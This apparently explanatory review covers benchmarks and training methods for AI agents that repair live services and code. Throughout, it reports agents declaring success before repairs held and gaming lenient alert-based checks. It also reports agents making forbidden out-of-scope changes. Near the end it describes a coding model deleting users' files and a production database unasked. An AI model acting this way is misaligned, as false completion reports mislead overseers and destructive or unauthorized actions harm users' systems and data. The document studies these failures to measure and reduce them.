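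In *Executable Ground Truth*, Dhatri C and Yashwanth had six models investigate logs and correct the faulty source file. The three models with reasoning repaired all five incidents, while the three without it repaired one each, mainly because they never finished. Five incidents are too few for a reliable rate, but choosing a remedy may be easier when every remedy is a code edit and the model can read the faulty file.

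### Sixty faults in an hour

Agents do far worse when faults overlap. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of three live applications and injected about 60 faults into each over an hour, with around six active at a time. The benchmark removed each fault after four to twelve minutes. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active.

The researchers conclude that when agents act, they usually reach the right service but apply a remedy that doesn't fix it. ReAct, a basic agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, took 46 actions with Kimi K2.5, and 44 of them involved faults that were never repaired. The same was true of 28 of the 30 actions taken by OpenSRE, an agent designed for operations.

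Reaching the right service is not strong evidence of a correct diagnosis. ReAct correctly identified both the faulty service and the faulty component or setting for only 7.9% of faults, so in most cases it was probably acting without knowing the cause. Online Boutique has 11 services and had an average of 5.8 faults active at once, so even an agent acting at random would often hit a faulty service. But chance alone can't explain ReAct's 44 out of 46, especially since the other two applications have more services.

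Keep-agent, which combines alert-grouping software with one model call per turn, provides a better test. With Kimi K2.5, it located 49.1% of the faults but repaired only 1.7%, a larger gap than R2Act's. In about 70% of the cases where it located the fault, it never acted on the faulty service, so most of the gap comes from failing to act on that service rather than from choosing the wrong remedy.

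The agents could restart or scale a service, roll it back, change its configuration, switch features on or off, or correct and redeploy its source code. Restarting was the easiest because it was the only one of these that an agent could do without first reporting an incident. Tian and colleagues classify the actions by the service they affected, not by remedy, so their results don't show how often the agents restarted a service.

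The paper describes two attempts to repair a bad image tag, a setting that points a service to a version of its software that doesn't exist. The correct remedy was a rollback. Keep-agent rolled the service back three minutes after the fault began, and it recovered. In another run, Claude Code found the right service but first made two configuration changes that didn't help and proposed an edit that the safety rules rejected. It rolled the service back only two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, too late to get credit. Claude Code wasted time on specific edits when a standard remedy would have worked, which is the opposite of applying a generic fix to a specific problem.

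The agents also had little time to find a defect, correct it and build a new version, because each turn ended after 110 seconds. Tian and colleagues deliberately chose two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and say that neither is the most capable available.

The same ReAct agent with Kimi K2.5 did far better in shorter runs with fewer faults. When the researchers injected five faults and left each one in place until the end of the run, it repaired 50.0% of them. With ten faults it repaired 18.3%, and in the full test 0.6%. The shorter runs also differed in other ways, including the time between turns, so the number of faults may not explain the whole decline. But to repair half the faults in the five-fault runs, the model must know many of the right remedies or be able to find them by trial and error.

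It also repaired more of those faults than it correctly located. In the five-fault runs, it located only 20.0%, so it repaired at least 30% of the faults without an exact diagnosis. In some of these cases, the diagnosis may have been right but received no credit because its wording differed from the accepted answer.

Tian and colleagues tested Runbook, which uses no language model and resembles the fixed table in R2Act. Runbook rolls a service back after error or delay alerts, adds copies when too few are running, and restarts the service after most other alerts. Of its 179 actions, only four reached a fault that was later repaired. Even so, its repair rate of 2.4% was the highest in the test, just ahead of the best language-model agents at 2.3%.

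## Do agents stop once the service looks healthy?

An agent that tries remedies on a live system also has to decide when to stop. It can usually see whether the alert has cleared and whether requests are succeeding, but not whether the fault will return. If training with unit-test rewards has taught models to work toward a passed check, agents would be expected to stop at the first remedy that makes the service look healthy. That would favor broad remedies, since restarting or rebuilding a service often clears an alert without anyone finding the fault.

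To detect whether an agent stops once the service looks healthy, researchers have to hold it to a stricter standard than the one it can check itself. Operations benchmarks vary widely in how strict they are.

### Three definitions of a repaired service

*ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) collects 102 scenarios from IT work, including site reliability. According to *Incident-Arena*, ITBench counts an incident as mitigated when its alert clears. An alert is typically a rule such as "more than 5% of requests failed in the last five minutes", so anything that interrupts the failures for long enough can clear it. Clark and colleagues report that in 8 of 18 ITBench mitigation problems, a script that only keeps restarting pods can clear the alert without fixing the defect.

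*AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) explicitly aims for narrow repairs. If one service has a wrong setting, the agent should correct that service and not reconfigure everything. But an incident can have several good repairs, so *AIOpsLab* checks the state of the whole system afterward, partly to catch damage to other services. *Incident-Arena* describes this test as checking whether every service is up. An agent that broke a neighboring service would fail, but one that redeployed the entire application would pass if every service came back up.

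SREGym, the benchmark by Clark and colleagues, also requires the fault itself to be gone. Each problem has its own checks, which cover the share of user requests that succeed as well as the state of the processes. An agent fails if it restarts the service and leaves the fault in place, but it can pass with a rebuild that removes the fault, regardless of what else the rebuild replaces.

A hypothetical example illustrates the difference. A shop's order service has lost one of its database permissions, and orders are failing. These are the likely verdicts on four remedies.

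| Remedy | ITBench: alert cleared | AIOpsLab: services up | SREGym: fault gone, system healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the missing permission | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Keep restarting the order service | Pass if the alert clears | Pass if the service is up when checked | Fail |
| Give the service every permission | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Replace the database with an empty one that has the right permissions | Pass | Pass | Pass unless requests need the lost data |

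Agents don't necessarily take advantage of a lenient check. The agents that Jha and colleagues tested resolved only 11.4% of the site reliability scenarios, while the restart script would have cleared 44% of the 18 problems. The two sets of problems may not match exactly, but agents good at quieting alerts by any means should have come closer to the script's score.

A strict check can also require a restart. Some SREGym problems involve overloads that sustain themselves. In one, a hotel-booking application allows each connection 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. A brief shortage of CPU makes requests time out together, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the shortage ends. Clark and colleagues explain that in such cases the agent must correct the setting, lift a limit on resources and restart the application to clear the traffic. In a related problem that also needed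 this broad remedy, one agent blamed a network rule that didn't exist, proposed specific repairs to that rule and never restarted anything.

### Two checks in Incident-Arena

*Incident-Arena*, published in October 2026, has 20 tasks on three live applications: a workplace messaging system modeled on Slack, the business software Frappe and the online-shop platform Saleor. The researchers ran ten models three times at every available reasoning setting, for 3,000 trials in total. Each agent had an hour and limited permissions.

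When the agent has finished, the benchmark applies two checks, and a trial must pass both. The first sends fresh traffic for three minutes and measures errors, delays and the share of requests handled properly. The second restarts the affected service, or repeats the fault's trigger, to see whether the repair holds. This second check also confirms that the agent changed only what the task allowed and left protected data intact. The researchers designed it to reject shortcuts such as emptying a queue, granting overly broad permissions or turning off traffic, so it should fail the last three remedies in the order-service example.

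| | Passed the durability, scope and data check | Failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Service healthy under traffic | 1,139 | 990 |
| Service not healthy under traffic | 246 | 625 |

The service was healthy under traffic in 2,129 trials, but 47% of those failed the second check. If the benchmark had used only the first check, the success rate would have been 71% instead of 38%.

The gap was largest on a messaging task with two planted faults, one of them in a pool of database connections. Agents got the service working under traffic in all 150 trials, but only 15 trials passed the second check. Agents carried out the complete repair in about 13% of trials, so they usually stopped with the application working but the repair unfinished.

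The paper's counts do not fully agree, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The table's verdicts add up to 1,861 failures, but the paper's analysis of failures covers 1,948. The table has 246 trials that failed only the traffic check, while the analysis includes 340 such trials among only those with the complete repair in place. These differences are too small to eliminate the gap between the two checks.

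### How the repairs failed

The researchers sorted the 1,948 failures by cause. Many trials went wrong in more than one way, so the counts overlap.

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The planted fault, or the damage it had done, was still there | 809 |
| The repair did not last | 782 |
| The agent declared success before the service had recovered | 756 |
| The agent changed a setting that the task did not permit | 448 |
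| The agent never declared that it had finished | 317 |

The forbidden changes most closely resemble broad repairs. The researchers had detailed records for 439 of the 448 failures. In 261 of them, the agent changed a different subsystem from the one with the fault. In another 70 it changed a neighboring setting in the right subsystem, and in 57 it changed the right setting too far. The other 51 involved protected settings of the database server.

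Some of these agents may have lacked the information to recognize that their changes were out of bounds. The instructions contained only the minimum needed to solve the task, and the checks were hidden. An engineer who suspected a second fault might reasonably have looked at another subsystem, although changing its settings is a bigger step. So although the repairs in all 261 cases went beyond the fault, they don't always show that the agent ignored a stated limit.

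Even so, these cases make up only 13% of the failures. Repairs that were too small or too temporary were much more common. For example, an agent can correct a setting in a running process without changing the stored configuration, so the service recovers at once but loses the correction at the next restart. Such a repair is narrow, and it looks complete until someone tests it.

The twelve tasks with more than one fault show what happens when an agent does too little.

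| Actions from the reference repair | Trials | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 964 | 53% |
| Some | 595 | 2.5% |
| None | 220 | 0% |

Agents declared success in 549 of the 595 partial repairs. This is strong evidence that they stop too early, but their mistake was repairing too little of the system. A model trained only to keep its changes small could make the same mistake.

### Trials that already had the full repair

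Many agents found the right repair quickly. They took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, and in 1,638 of the 2,967 trials with usable records they eventually took every action in the reference repair. But 672 of those 1,638 trials (41%) failed even though the whole repair was in place.

Almost exactly half of them, 340, failed only because the service had not recovered under traffic. In some, a restart was still in progress or a queue was draining. More often, the fault had left a backlog or inconsistent records that the agent also had to clear, and most of these services did not return to normal during the three graded minutes.

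Another 329 cases failed the second check. The researchers describe these failures as agents undoing their own success. In 145 cases, the agent moved scheduled maintenance to another unsafe time. In 38, it corrected the size of a connection pool, then raised it above the permitted maximum.

Agents that made no further changes after the full repair did better than those that continued.

| After the full repair | Trials | Passed |
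|---|---|---|
| Made no further change | 638 | 69.6% |
| Made further changes | 931 | 53.0% |
| Declared success within 2 minutes | 441 | 71.7% |
| Declared success after 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 59.9% |
| Declared success after 10 minutes or more | 143 | 18.6% |

Most agents kept changing things after the repair, but this could still fit the idea that agents stop once the service looks healthy, because a correct repair can take several minutes to show its effect. An agent that judges its work by the alert may see errors continuing, conclude that the repair has failed and try something else. Relying on the alert could also make an agent stop too early if the service recovers only for a moment. To test this, researchers would need to compare the alerts and measurements from when agents stopped with those from when they continued.

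The comparison also doesn't prove that the extra changes caused the failures. Agents may have kept working because something else was wrong, in which case those trials were already less likely to pass. Differences between tasks don't explain the result on delay. On eleven of the twelve tasks with enough data, agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action passed more often than those that took at least five minutes. The average gap was 20 points. But trials of the same task can still go differently, and an agent whose repair has gone badly will naturally take longer.

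Checking the system more often did not reliably help either. After the full repair, agents that made at least nine checks without changing anything passed 52.3% of the time, compared with 63.4% for those that made fewer than five. Here too, agents may have checked more often because they saw signs of trouble.

More reasoning made little difference. Across the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest. This gain of 4.6 points could easily be chance, since its uncertainty interval runs from −4.8 to +13.8. The average trial cost 2.3 times as much at the highest setting. The pass rate rose 9.7 points on tasks with several faults but fell 3.1 points on tasks with one. Extra reasoning may help an agent find a second fault, but there were too few tasks to be sure.

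### A repair that held for less than a second

The most direct evidence that agents stop after one good result comes from a small side experiment in *Incident-Arena*. The researchers altered a database task so that an outside process, which the agent couldn't reach, brought the fault back about once a second. No repair could last. They ran one agent 17 times on the altered task and 17 times on the original, and asked it to report whether it had resolved the fault.

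On the original task, the agent repaired the fault every time and reported this correctly. On the altered task, it reported success in 11 of 17 trials. In each of those 11, its test write to the database succeeded because it happened to run just before the fault returned. A second test a few seconds later would have exposed the problem.

In these trials, the agent relied on a test that was too brief; it did not ignore evidence of a fault. The researchers ran the experiment to find out whether a false report could get past their traffic check, and none did. They offer the result as evidence about that check, not about agents. With one agent and 17 trials, the experiment shows that this kind of mistake happens, but not how common it is in ordinary work.

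### Human and automated database repairs

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with human engineers on database incidents, a comparison *Incident-Arena* lacks. The agents are put in charge of a running PostgreSQL database and have to find a cause among thousands of measurements, business logs and other users' activity. Faults can spread from one part of the database to another, and an incident may have several remedies with different operational costs.

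*Incident-Arena* reports that human database administrators safely repaired the database in 99 of the 106 scenarios (93.4%), while the best automated baseline did so in 19 (17.9%). People therefore had enough information to repair nearly all the databases without causing harm, so impossible tasks can't explain the low automated score.

The gap is much wider than any between models in Incident-Arena, but it doesn't measure the habit of broad repair. A safe-repair rate counts both a damaging repair and a failure to repair anything as failures. An agent could score 17.9% because it restarts databases carelessly or because it rarely finds the cause. Ten scenarios combine misleading alerts with a real fault, and an agent that merely follows the alerts would probably do badly on those.

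"Safe" also has a narrower meaning in DBA-Bench than in Incident-Arena. According to Incident-Arena's comparison of benchmarks, DBA-Bench checks for collateral damage and the scope of the repair but does not retest the repair after a wait or a restart, so some of the repairs it accepts might not last. The comparison shows a similar gap in SREGym, though Clark and colleagues say that for self-sustaining overloads their check keeps monitoring the system for a relapse.

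### Is a reward for apparent completion the cause?

These benchmarks test models only after training, so they don't show whether rewards taught agents to stop too early. Agents could do so for several other reasons. They may not know how long a queue takes to drain, and in Incident-Arena they had no clock. Its hidden checks also covered requirements that agents could not always have inferred.

Agents also settle on a diagnosis too early, before the service looks healthy. Clark and colleagues found that agents usually treat the first plausible abnormality as the cause. In one problem, a shop's front end was missing a setting. One agent blamed a low memory limit on another service and raised it, but the front end stayed broken. In another problem, the fault was a wrong database password. An agent considered the password several times in one run but still settled on a shortage of memory. SREGym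 does not tell agents whether a diagnosis is correct, so they did not stop because a check had passed. A general tendency to accept the first plausible answer would explain both these cases and the early declarations of success. The agents' preference for blaming memory also fits the first explanation, because raising a memory limit is a common remedy.

Differences between models also make a single cause less likely. *Incident-Arena* counted each failure once, under the first rule it broke. Forbidden changes accounted for 30.9% of Grok 4.7's failures and 8.7% of GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, 59.0%, and its most common failure was never declaring success at all (31.8%), which doesn't fit well with the idea that it stops as soon as the service looks healthy. Claude Opus 5.5 fits the idea better, since it declared success too early in 32.4% of its failures. Most of the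 companies' models ran in their own agent software, so the differences may not come from the models alone.

Rewards of this kind could matter more in the future. Chen, Shetty and colleagues propose using AIOpsLab to train agents as well as test them. Clark and colleagues call a reinforcement-learning version of SREGym a clear next step. They count 3,623 workable fault-component pairs, each of which could become a training task. If developers rewarded agents for clearing an alert, the restart script would earn full reward on those 8 ITBench problems, just as a needless rewrite does when it passes its unit tests. Training one copy of a model with that reward and another with Incident-Arena's two checks would show how much the reward changes the model's behavior on new incidents.

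The results so far are consistent with the idea that agents were rewarded for repairs that looked complete, but they support it better as an explanation for shallow repairs than for broad ones. Agents often took a working service as proof that the repair was finished, and most of the resulting failures involved a missed fault, leftover damage or a correction that didn't last. Such a reward would favor whichever repair made the service look healthy soonest, broad or narrow. That could be restarting everything or changing a single setting in a way that is lost the next time the service starts.

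## Can training for small edits remove the habit?

If rewarding only passed tests leaves broad repairs in place, a different reward might make repairs narrow. How easily training changes the habit also indicates whether it is a tendency or a missing skill. If the model can already find the small repair, a little training should change the habit without harming its other abilities. But a model that rewrites a function because it can't locate the fault would first have to learn to locate it.

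### Four ways to train for small edits

One method is imitation, in which researchers show a model faulty programs and train it to reproduce the corrected versions. Most of a corrected program is a copy of the faulty one, but ordinary training doesn't tell the model which parts to copy. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, line up the two versions, mark the tokens that match, and give those tokens extra weight. Training then minimizes

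$$\text{loss} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(-\log p_t)}{\sum_t w_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token at position $t$. The weight $w_t$ is 2 for a token the model should copy and 1 for any other, so rewording a line that needed no change costs twice as much.

The other three methods use reinforcement learning. Ke and colleagues keep the unit-test reward and subtract a small penalty for edited lines, a method they call EA-GRPO. A failed repair earns 0, and a passing one earns

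$$R = 1 - \beta\,\sigma(z).$$

Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the edit is larger than the average passing attempt at the same task, $\sigma$ maps $z$ to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The penalty applies only if at least 80% of the attempts pass, so that the model learns to repair the program before it learns to edit less. Although the penalty is at most 0.05, it can still affect training strongly because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If a group consists of one small fix and one rewrite, and both pass, the fix gets a reward of 0.987 and the rewrite gets 0.963. Rescaling turns these into advantages of +1 and −1.

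Zhu and colleagues penalize excess edit distance, $e$, much more heavily:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0.1 - e & \text{if the tests pass,} \\ -0.2 & \text{if they fail.} \end{cases}$$

The fourth method, PreciseCoder, gives credit for edits that the tests confirm were needed. Zhan and colleagues use the reward

$$R = \tfrac{2}{3}\,u + \tfrac{1}{3}\,F_1, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

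where $u$ is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. They chose $F_1$ over edit size because size says little about whether a repair works. In their untrained models, $F_1$ had a correlation of more than 0.62 with passing the tests and, among passing repairs, more than 0.82 with making a smaller edit.

### Three attempts under two rewards

The 20-line function from the earlier examples has 160 tokens and one faulty line. Suppose a model makes three attempts: the one-line fix, a 12-line rewrite that passes and differs from the faulty program in 80 tokens, and a one-line edit that fails. The 12-line rewrite has an excess of 0.49, so Zhu and colleagues' reward for it is 0.1 − 0.49 = −0.39. The rewrite's precision is 1/12 and its recall is 1, so its $F_1$ is about 0.15 and its PreciseCoder reward is 0.72.

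| Attempt | Excess-distance reward | Advantage | PreciseCoder reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line fix | 0.10 | +0.26 | 1.00 | +0.94 |
| 12-line rewrite, passes | −0.39 | −0.23 | 0.72 | +0.30 |
| One-line edit, fails | −0.20 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −1.23 |

For the excess-distance reward, the advantage is the reward minus the group's average. PreciseCoder standardizes $u$ and $F_1$ separately before combining them, and the table leaves out a final rescaling that doesn't affect the order.

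The excess-distance reward scores a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 lower than a failure, so training discourages the working rewrite more than the broken one-line edit. That could be a bad lesson on a hard task that the model can pass only by rewriting. PreciseCoder reinforces the small fix more, but it still reinforces the rewrite. Zhan and colleagues proved that, in groups of six attempts, a passing repair always gets a larger advantage than a failing one if the weight on $F_1$ is below 0.37, and they set the weight to one third. EA-GRPO would treat the two passing repairs equally here, because its penalty would not apply when only two of the three attempts passed.

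### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues compared four kinds of training on the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using 4,141 programs with injected faults. They tested each version on the 14 types of fault it had trained on and on 20 new types. They also used the LiveCodeBench benchmark to check whether the model could still write programs from scratch. It had scored 32.6% before this training.

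| Training | Pass rate, familiar faults | Pass rate, new faults | Excess, new faults | Change on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the known smallest repair | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Imitate its own smallest passing repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning with the excess-distance reward | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

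The model that imitated the known repairs had apparently learned to undo 14 particular kinds of damage. Its tiny average edit on new faults is not much of a success, because the average includes only the repairs that passed, and fewer than half did. Reinforcement learning did about as well on new faults as on familiar ones and did not reduce the model's general coding ability. It used 16 attempts per program, compared with eight for the second and third methods, but it still made smaller edits than either when the researchers limited it to eight.

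Imitation training can work better if it shows the model what to preserve by giving extra weight to copied tokens. Yang and colleagues give an example from a real Java project, where a loop stops instead of skipping one option because someone wrote `break` instead of `continue`. The untrained model rewrote the condition, moved another statement and failed the tests. After ordinary imitation training, it passed but added an unneeded check for empty values. After training with the extra weight, it changed only the incorrect word.

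The weight on copying has to be moderate. On real Java faults, raising it from 1 to 2 improved one model's pass rate from 8.3% to 10.1% and cut its average edit from 111 to 81 characters. At a weight of 4, the pass rate fell back to 8.2% and the average edit grew to 107 characters. Yang and colleagues think that too much weight on copying leaves too little training on the correction itself.

### What small edits cost in pass rate

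Ke and colleagues found that models repaired more programs after EA-GRPO than before, even though a penalty on edit size could have discouraged necessary changes. In this table, a "smallest repair" passes the tests and changes no more lines than the known repair.

| Model and language | Pass rate, before → after | Rate of smallest repairs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, Python | 53.8% → 79.1% | 33.7% → 68.0% |
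| 7 billion, Python | 86.3% → 91.2% | 60.7% → 81.6% |
| 3 billion, Verilog | 45.9% → 52.6% | 34.1% → 37.4% |
| 7 billion, Verilog | 57.4% → 68.7% | 36.7% → 68.1% |

Training for correctness alone made most of these models' repairs less precise, and it did not produce a clearly higher pass rate in any of the four cases. Its largest lead was 1.5 points, for the smaller model on Python. Making the penalty heavier, by raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.25, lowered the larger model's Python pass rate to 88.8% and its rate of smallest repairs to 77.9%. Small edits can also speed up generation when software predicts that the model's output will copy the input. With this technique, EA-GRPO made generation up to 15% faster, while training for correctness alone made it up to 35% slower.

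Zhan and colleagues tested EA-GRPO against PreciseCoder on newer Qwen models and held-out single-line faults. Models trained on unit tests alone had changed an average of 8 to 14 lines per program.

| Model size | Training | Pass rate | Edit precision | Mean lines changed | No-edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | EA-GRPO | 53.3% | 58.6% | 3.7 | 43.3% |
| 4 billion | PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% |
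| 9 billion | EA-GRPO | 59.3% | 67.0% | 3.5 | 47.0% |
| 9 billion | PreciseCoder | 62.5% | 67.7% | 3.0 | 51.6% |
| 27 billion | EA-GRPO | 77.3% | 77.0% | 2.7 | 44.4% |
| 27 billion | PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% |

PreciseCoder's pass rates were within 1.4 points of those from unit-test training at the two smaller model sizes and 3 points higher at the largest. It beat EA-GRPO on every measure in the table, but some gaps are small. At 9 billion parameters, the difference in precision is less than the variation between PreciseCoder's three runs. Zhan and colleagues also used EA-GRPO's published settings without tuning them for these models. Either reward therefore removes most of the excess on these programs, and the choice between them matters less than including some term for the edit in the reward. Unlike EA-GRPO, PreciseCoder requires a known repair for every training task.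 It also adds 5% to 7% to training time.

The no-edit rate rose even though the training data contained no correct programs. Across all trained and untrained Qwen models, this rate correlated with edit precision at 0.87. Zhan and colleagues conclude that precise editing and leaving correct code alone are closely linked skills.

But the models were still slow to recognize correct code. The 4-billion-parameter PreciseCoder model left 63% of correct programs unchanged when it reached its reasoning limit, but only 15% when it finished earlier. The 9-billion-parameter model reached the 16,384-token limit on 99% of the correct programs. It proposed one possible fault after another, and the more it considered, the more likely it was to return the code unchanged.

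### Larger programs and real faults

Most of these results come from small models and faults that researchers injected, so the training might have taught the models little more than to reverse planted errors. On injected faults, the right answer is nearly always a small edit. When Zhu and colleagues based the reward on edit size alone, the pass rate on new faults was still 77.5%, which they attribute largely to how they built the dataset. Training of this kind never includes a fault that calls for a redesign, and it might teach a model to patch the symptom.

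Zhu and colleagues trained models on Python programs and tested them on single-method faults from Defects4J, a collection of faults from real Java projects. The 4-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while its pass rate barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%. The 14-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074, and its pass rate went from 14.9% to 14.5%. The preference for small edits carried over to another language and to real faults, but both models failed on the great majority of those faults.

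Yang and colleagues also tested three models on Defects4J after training them on 1,535 corrected solutions to exercises and contest problems. The median correction changed 11 lines, so the models did not learn only from tiny repairs. Pass rates rose from 5.8–9.7% to 10.1–13.0%, and the average edit shrank by 43% to 64%. Asking one of the models for a minimal change before this training did not shrink its edits. Each average covers only the faults that version of the model repaired, so part of the reduction could come from a different mix of faults.

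The hardest test was SWE-bench Verified, where Zhan and colleagues ran their models as agents on whole Python projects. They measured how much larger a successful patch was than the developers' own patch.

| Model | Tasks solved | Extra lines compared with developers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion, unit tests only | 28.1% | 58% |
| 9 billion, EA-GRPO | 27.1% | 37% |
| 9 billion, PreciseCoder | 32.7% | 29% |
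| 27 billion, unit tests only | 69.5% | 47% |
| 27 billion, PreciseCoder | 70.8% | 42% |

The training used only single-line faults in single files, so the 9-billion-parameter result is impressive. At 27 billion parameters, the benefit over unit-test training is much smaller. The difference in tasks solved is about six or seven out of 500, and the patches were still 42% larger than the developers'. When the developers' fix was already in place, the PreciseCoder agent broke 8.9% of the projects, compared with 13.1% after unit-test training and 11.0% for the untrained model.

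Nobody outside the companies that build leading models can run the same training on them. In the models Zhan and colleagues tested, the gain in precision on small programs did not shrink with size. It was 29 points at 4 billion parameters, 24 at 9 billion and 29 at 27 billion. Larger models would therefore plausibly respond too, though the weaker result on whole projects suggests that single-line training tasks may not be enough.

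### Preference or missing skill?

Several results suggest that the habit is a preference, since a small change in training alters it a great deal. When Zhan and colleagues raised the weight on $F_1$ from zero to one sixth, the 4-billion-parameter model's precision rose from 33.4% to 63.6%, and its pass rate fell by only 2.9 points. Raising the weight further, even to five sixths, made little difference.

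Zhu and colleagues also got most of the effect by training small adapters, which are sets of parameters added to a model without changing the original ones. An adapter's rank sets its size. The excess was 0.051 at rank 64, practically the same as the 0.050 from training the whole model, and still 0.166 at rank 1. They conclude from this that edit size is largely a matter of style. However, the pass rate also rose with adapter size, from 73.8% at rank 1 to 80.5% at rank 16. Adapters can evidently improve a model's ability to repair code as well as its style, which weakens the evidence for their conclusion.

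Zhan and colleagues counted how often the models' written reasoning quoted every faulty line word for word. At 9 billion parameters, the model trained on unit tests did so on 78% of tasks and the PreciseCoder model on 71%, yet the first model's edit precision was only 42%, against 68% for the second. Quoting a line doesn't prove that the model recognized the fault, but a failure to find the faulty lines probably doesn't explain the gap in precision.

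At 4 billion parameters, the same count suggests that the model lacked the skill. The PreciseCoder model quoted every faulty line on 67% of tasks, compared with 40% after unit-test training and 36% before any of this training. In Ke and colleagues' experiments, training also did more than bring out small repairs the model could already make. Before EA-GRPO, their larger model found a smallest repair within ten tries on about 74% of the Python tasks. Afterward, it found one in a single try on 82%.

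Patching someone else's program may also be harder for a model than writing its own. Stoica and Rebedea (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, gave three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.1, faulty solutions to competitive programming problems. The models changed more lines than the human fixes did and sometimes wrote an entirely new solution. They also solved more problems by starting from scratch than by patching, even when the faulty program was close to the human fix. Rewriting can therefore be the more reliable way for a model to reach a correct solution, so a reward for small edits would have to improve its patching as well as discourage rewrites.

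Zhan and colleagues inserted the reasoning of the trained 9-billion-parameter model into the untrained version and had that version write the repair immediately. This recovered 73% of the gain in pass rate from training and 60% of the gain in precision. So the untrained model could write much better repairs once it had a good account of what was wrong and which edits were worth making. It mostly lacked the ability to produce that account itself, so the problem was not purely a tendency to make large edits or an inability to write small ones.

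### An internal direction for editing

Researchers can also change a model's willingness to edit without training it. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) first asked two models to repair the same 800 C++ programs repeatedly, with no memory of earlier rounds. The programs were solutions to 20 contest problems, and only some were correct.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and could fix one fault per round, a round broke a working program 29.3% of the time and repaired a broken one 6.2% of the time. Damage and repair were more balanced when the model rewrote the whole file. In some runs, the model never settled on a final version. In one, it changed a length from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round, and gave a confident reason each time.

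Wang-Lin and colleagues then looked inside the other model, Qwen2.5-7B. They collected programs that the model was at least 90% sure contained a bug and programs that it was equally sure did not. For each group they averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. The difference between the two averages is a direction $v$, and adding a multiple of it steers the model:

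$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \gamma v.$$

With $\gamma$ at −0.5, the model made no edits, so it left every correct program intact and repaired none of the faulty ones. With $\gamma$ at +0.5, it attempted more edits, but it often quoted code that wasn't in the program, so those edits could not take effect. In a toy example, a program printed "Hello, Word!" and the unsteered model corrected the spelling. With strong negative steering, the model's output described the text as correct.

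The direction therefore controls how readily this model edits, but not how widely, since the prompt allowed only one change at a time. Turning it down suppresses edits for both real and imagined faults. PreciseCoder must be more selective, since it raised both the no-edit rate and the pass rate. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and larger models may not have such a simple control.

### Training agents against destructive actions

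For agents that run commands, the closest equivalent is training against destructive actions. Companies describe this training in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2-Codex (2025) already had a section on the subject. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that simple requests such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run commands that permanently delete data. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the task.

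OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to the reinforcement learning. This user made conflicting edits during a task, and the agent earned a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI also added instructions to its Codex software so that the agent would ask about conflicting edits before continuing. It then built a test of whether the model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions.

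Like PreciseCoder's, this reward depends on what the agent did along the way as well as the final result, but it covers a much narrower behavior. An agent could leave all the user's edits alone and still restart a service or rebuild an environment unnecessarily. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that GPT-5.3 Codex, among other models, made needless changes to code that someone had already fixed.

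Reports of destructive actions continued with later models. Daniel Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) collects users' accounts of GPT-5.6 Sol deleting files in the summer of 2026. One user lost nearly every file on a Mac during a cleanup task, and another lost a production database after the model ran "destructive integration tests" without being asked. Vaughan adds that OpenAI's June preview system card had already classified unauthorized destructive actions as a form of misalignment. According to an unsigned summary on the site 0dev, OpenAI responded with more reinforcement learning for safety, stricter automatic checks on deletion commands and an instruction about reusing system settings.

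A handful of complaints can't show how often the model does this, or how its rate compares with its predecessors'. All the deletions Vaughan found happened in full-access mode, with no sandbox to confine the agent. By default, Codex limits file changes to the user's current project, so a sandboxed agent that tried to wipe the rest of the disk would have failed, and its user would have had little to report. To find out whether the added training works, OpenAI would have to count attempted deletions with the sandbox and the automatic checks held constant.
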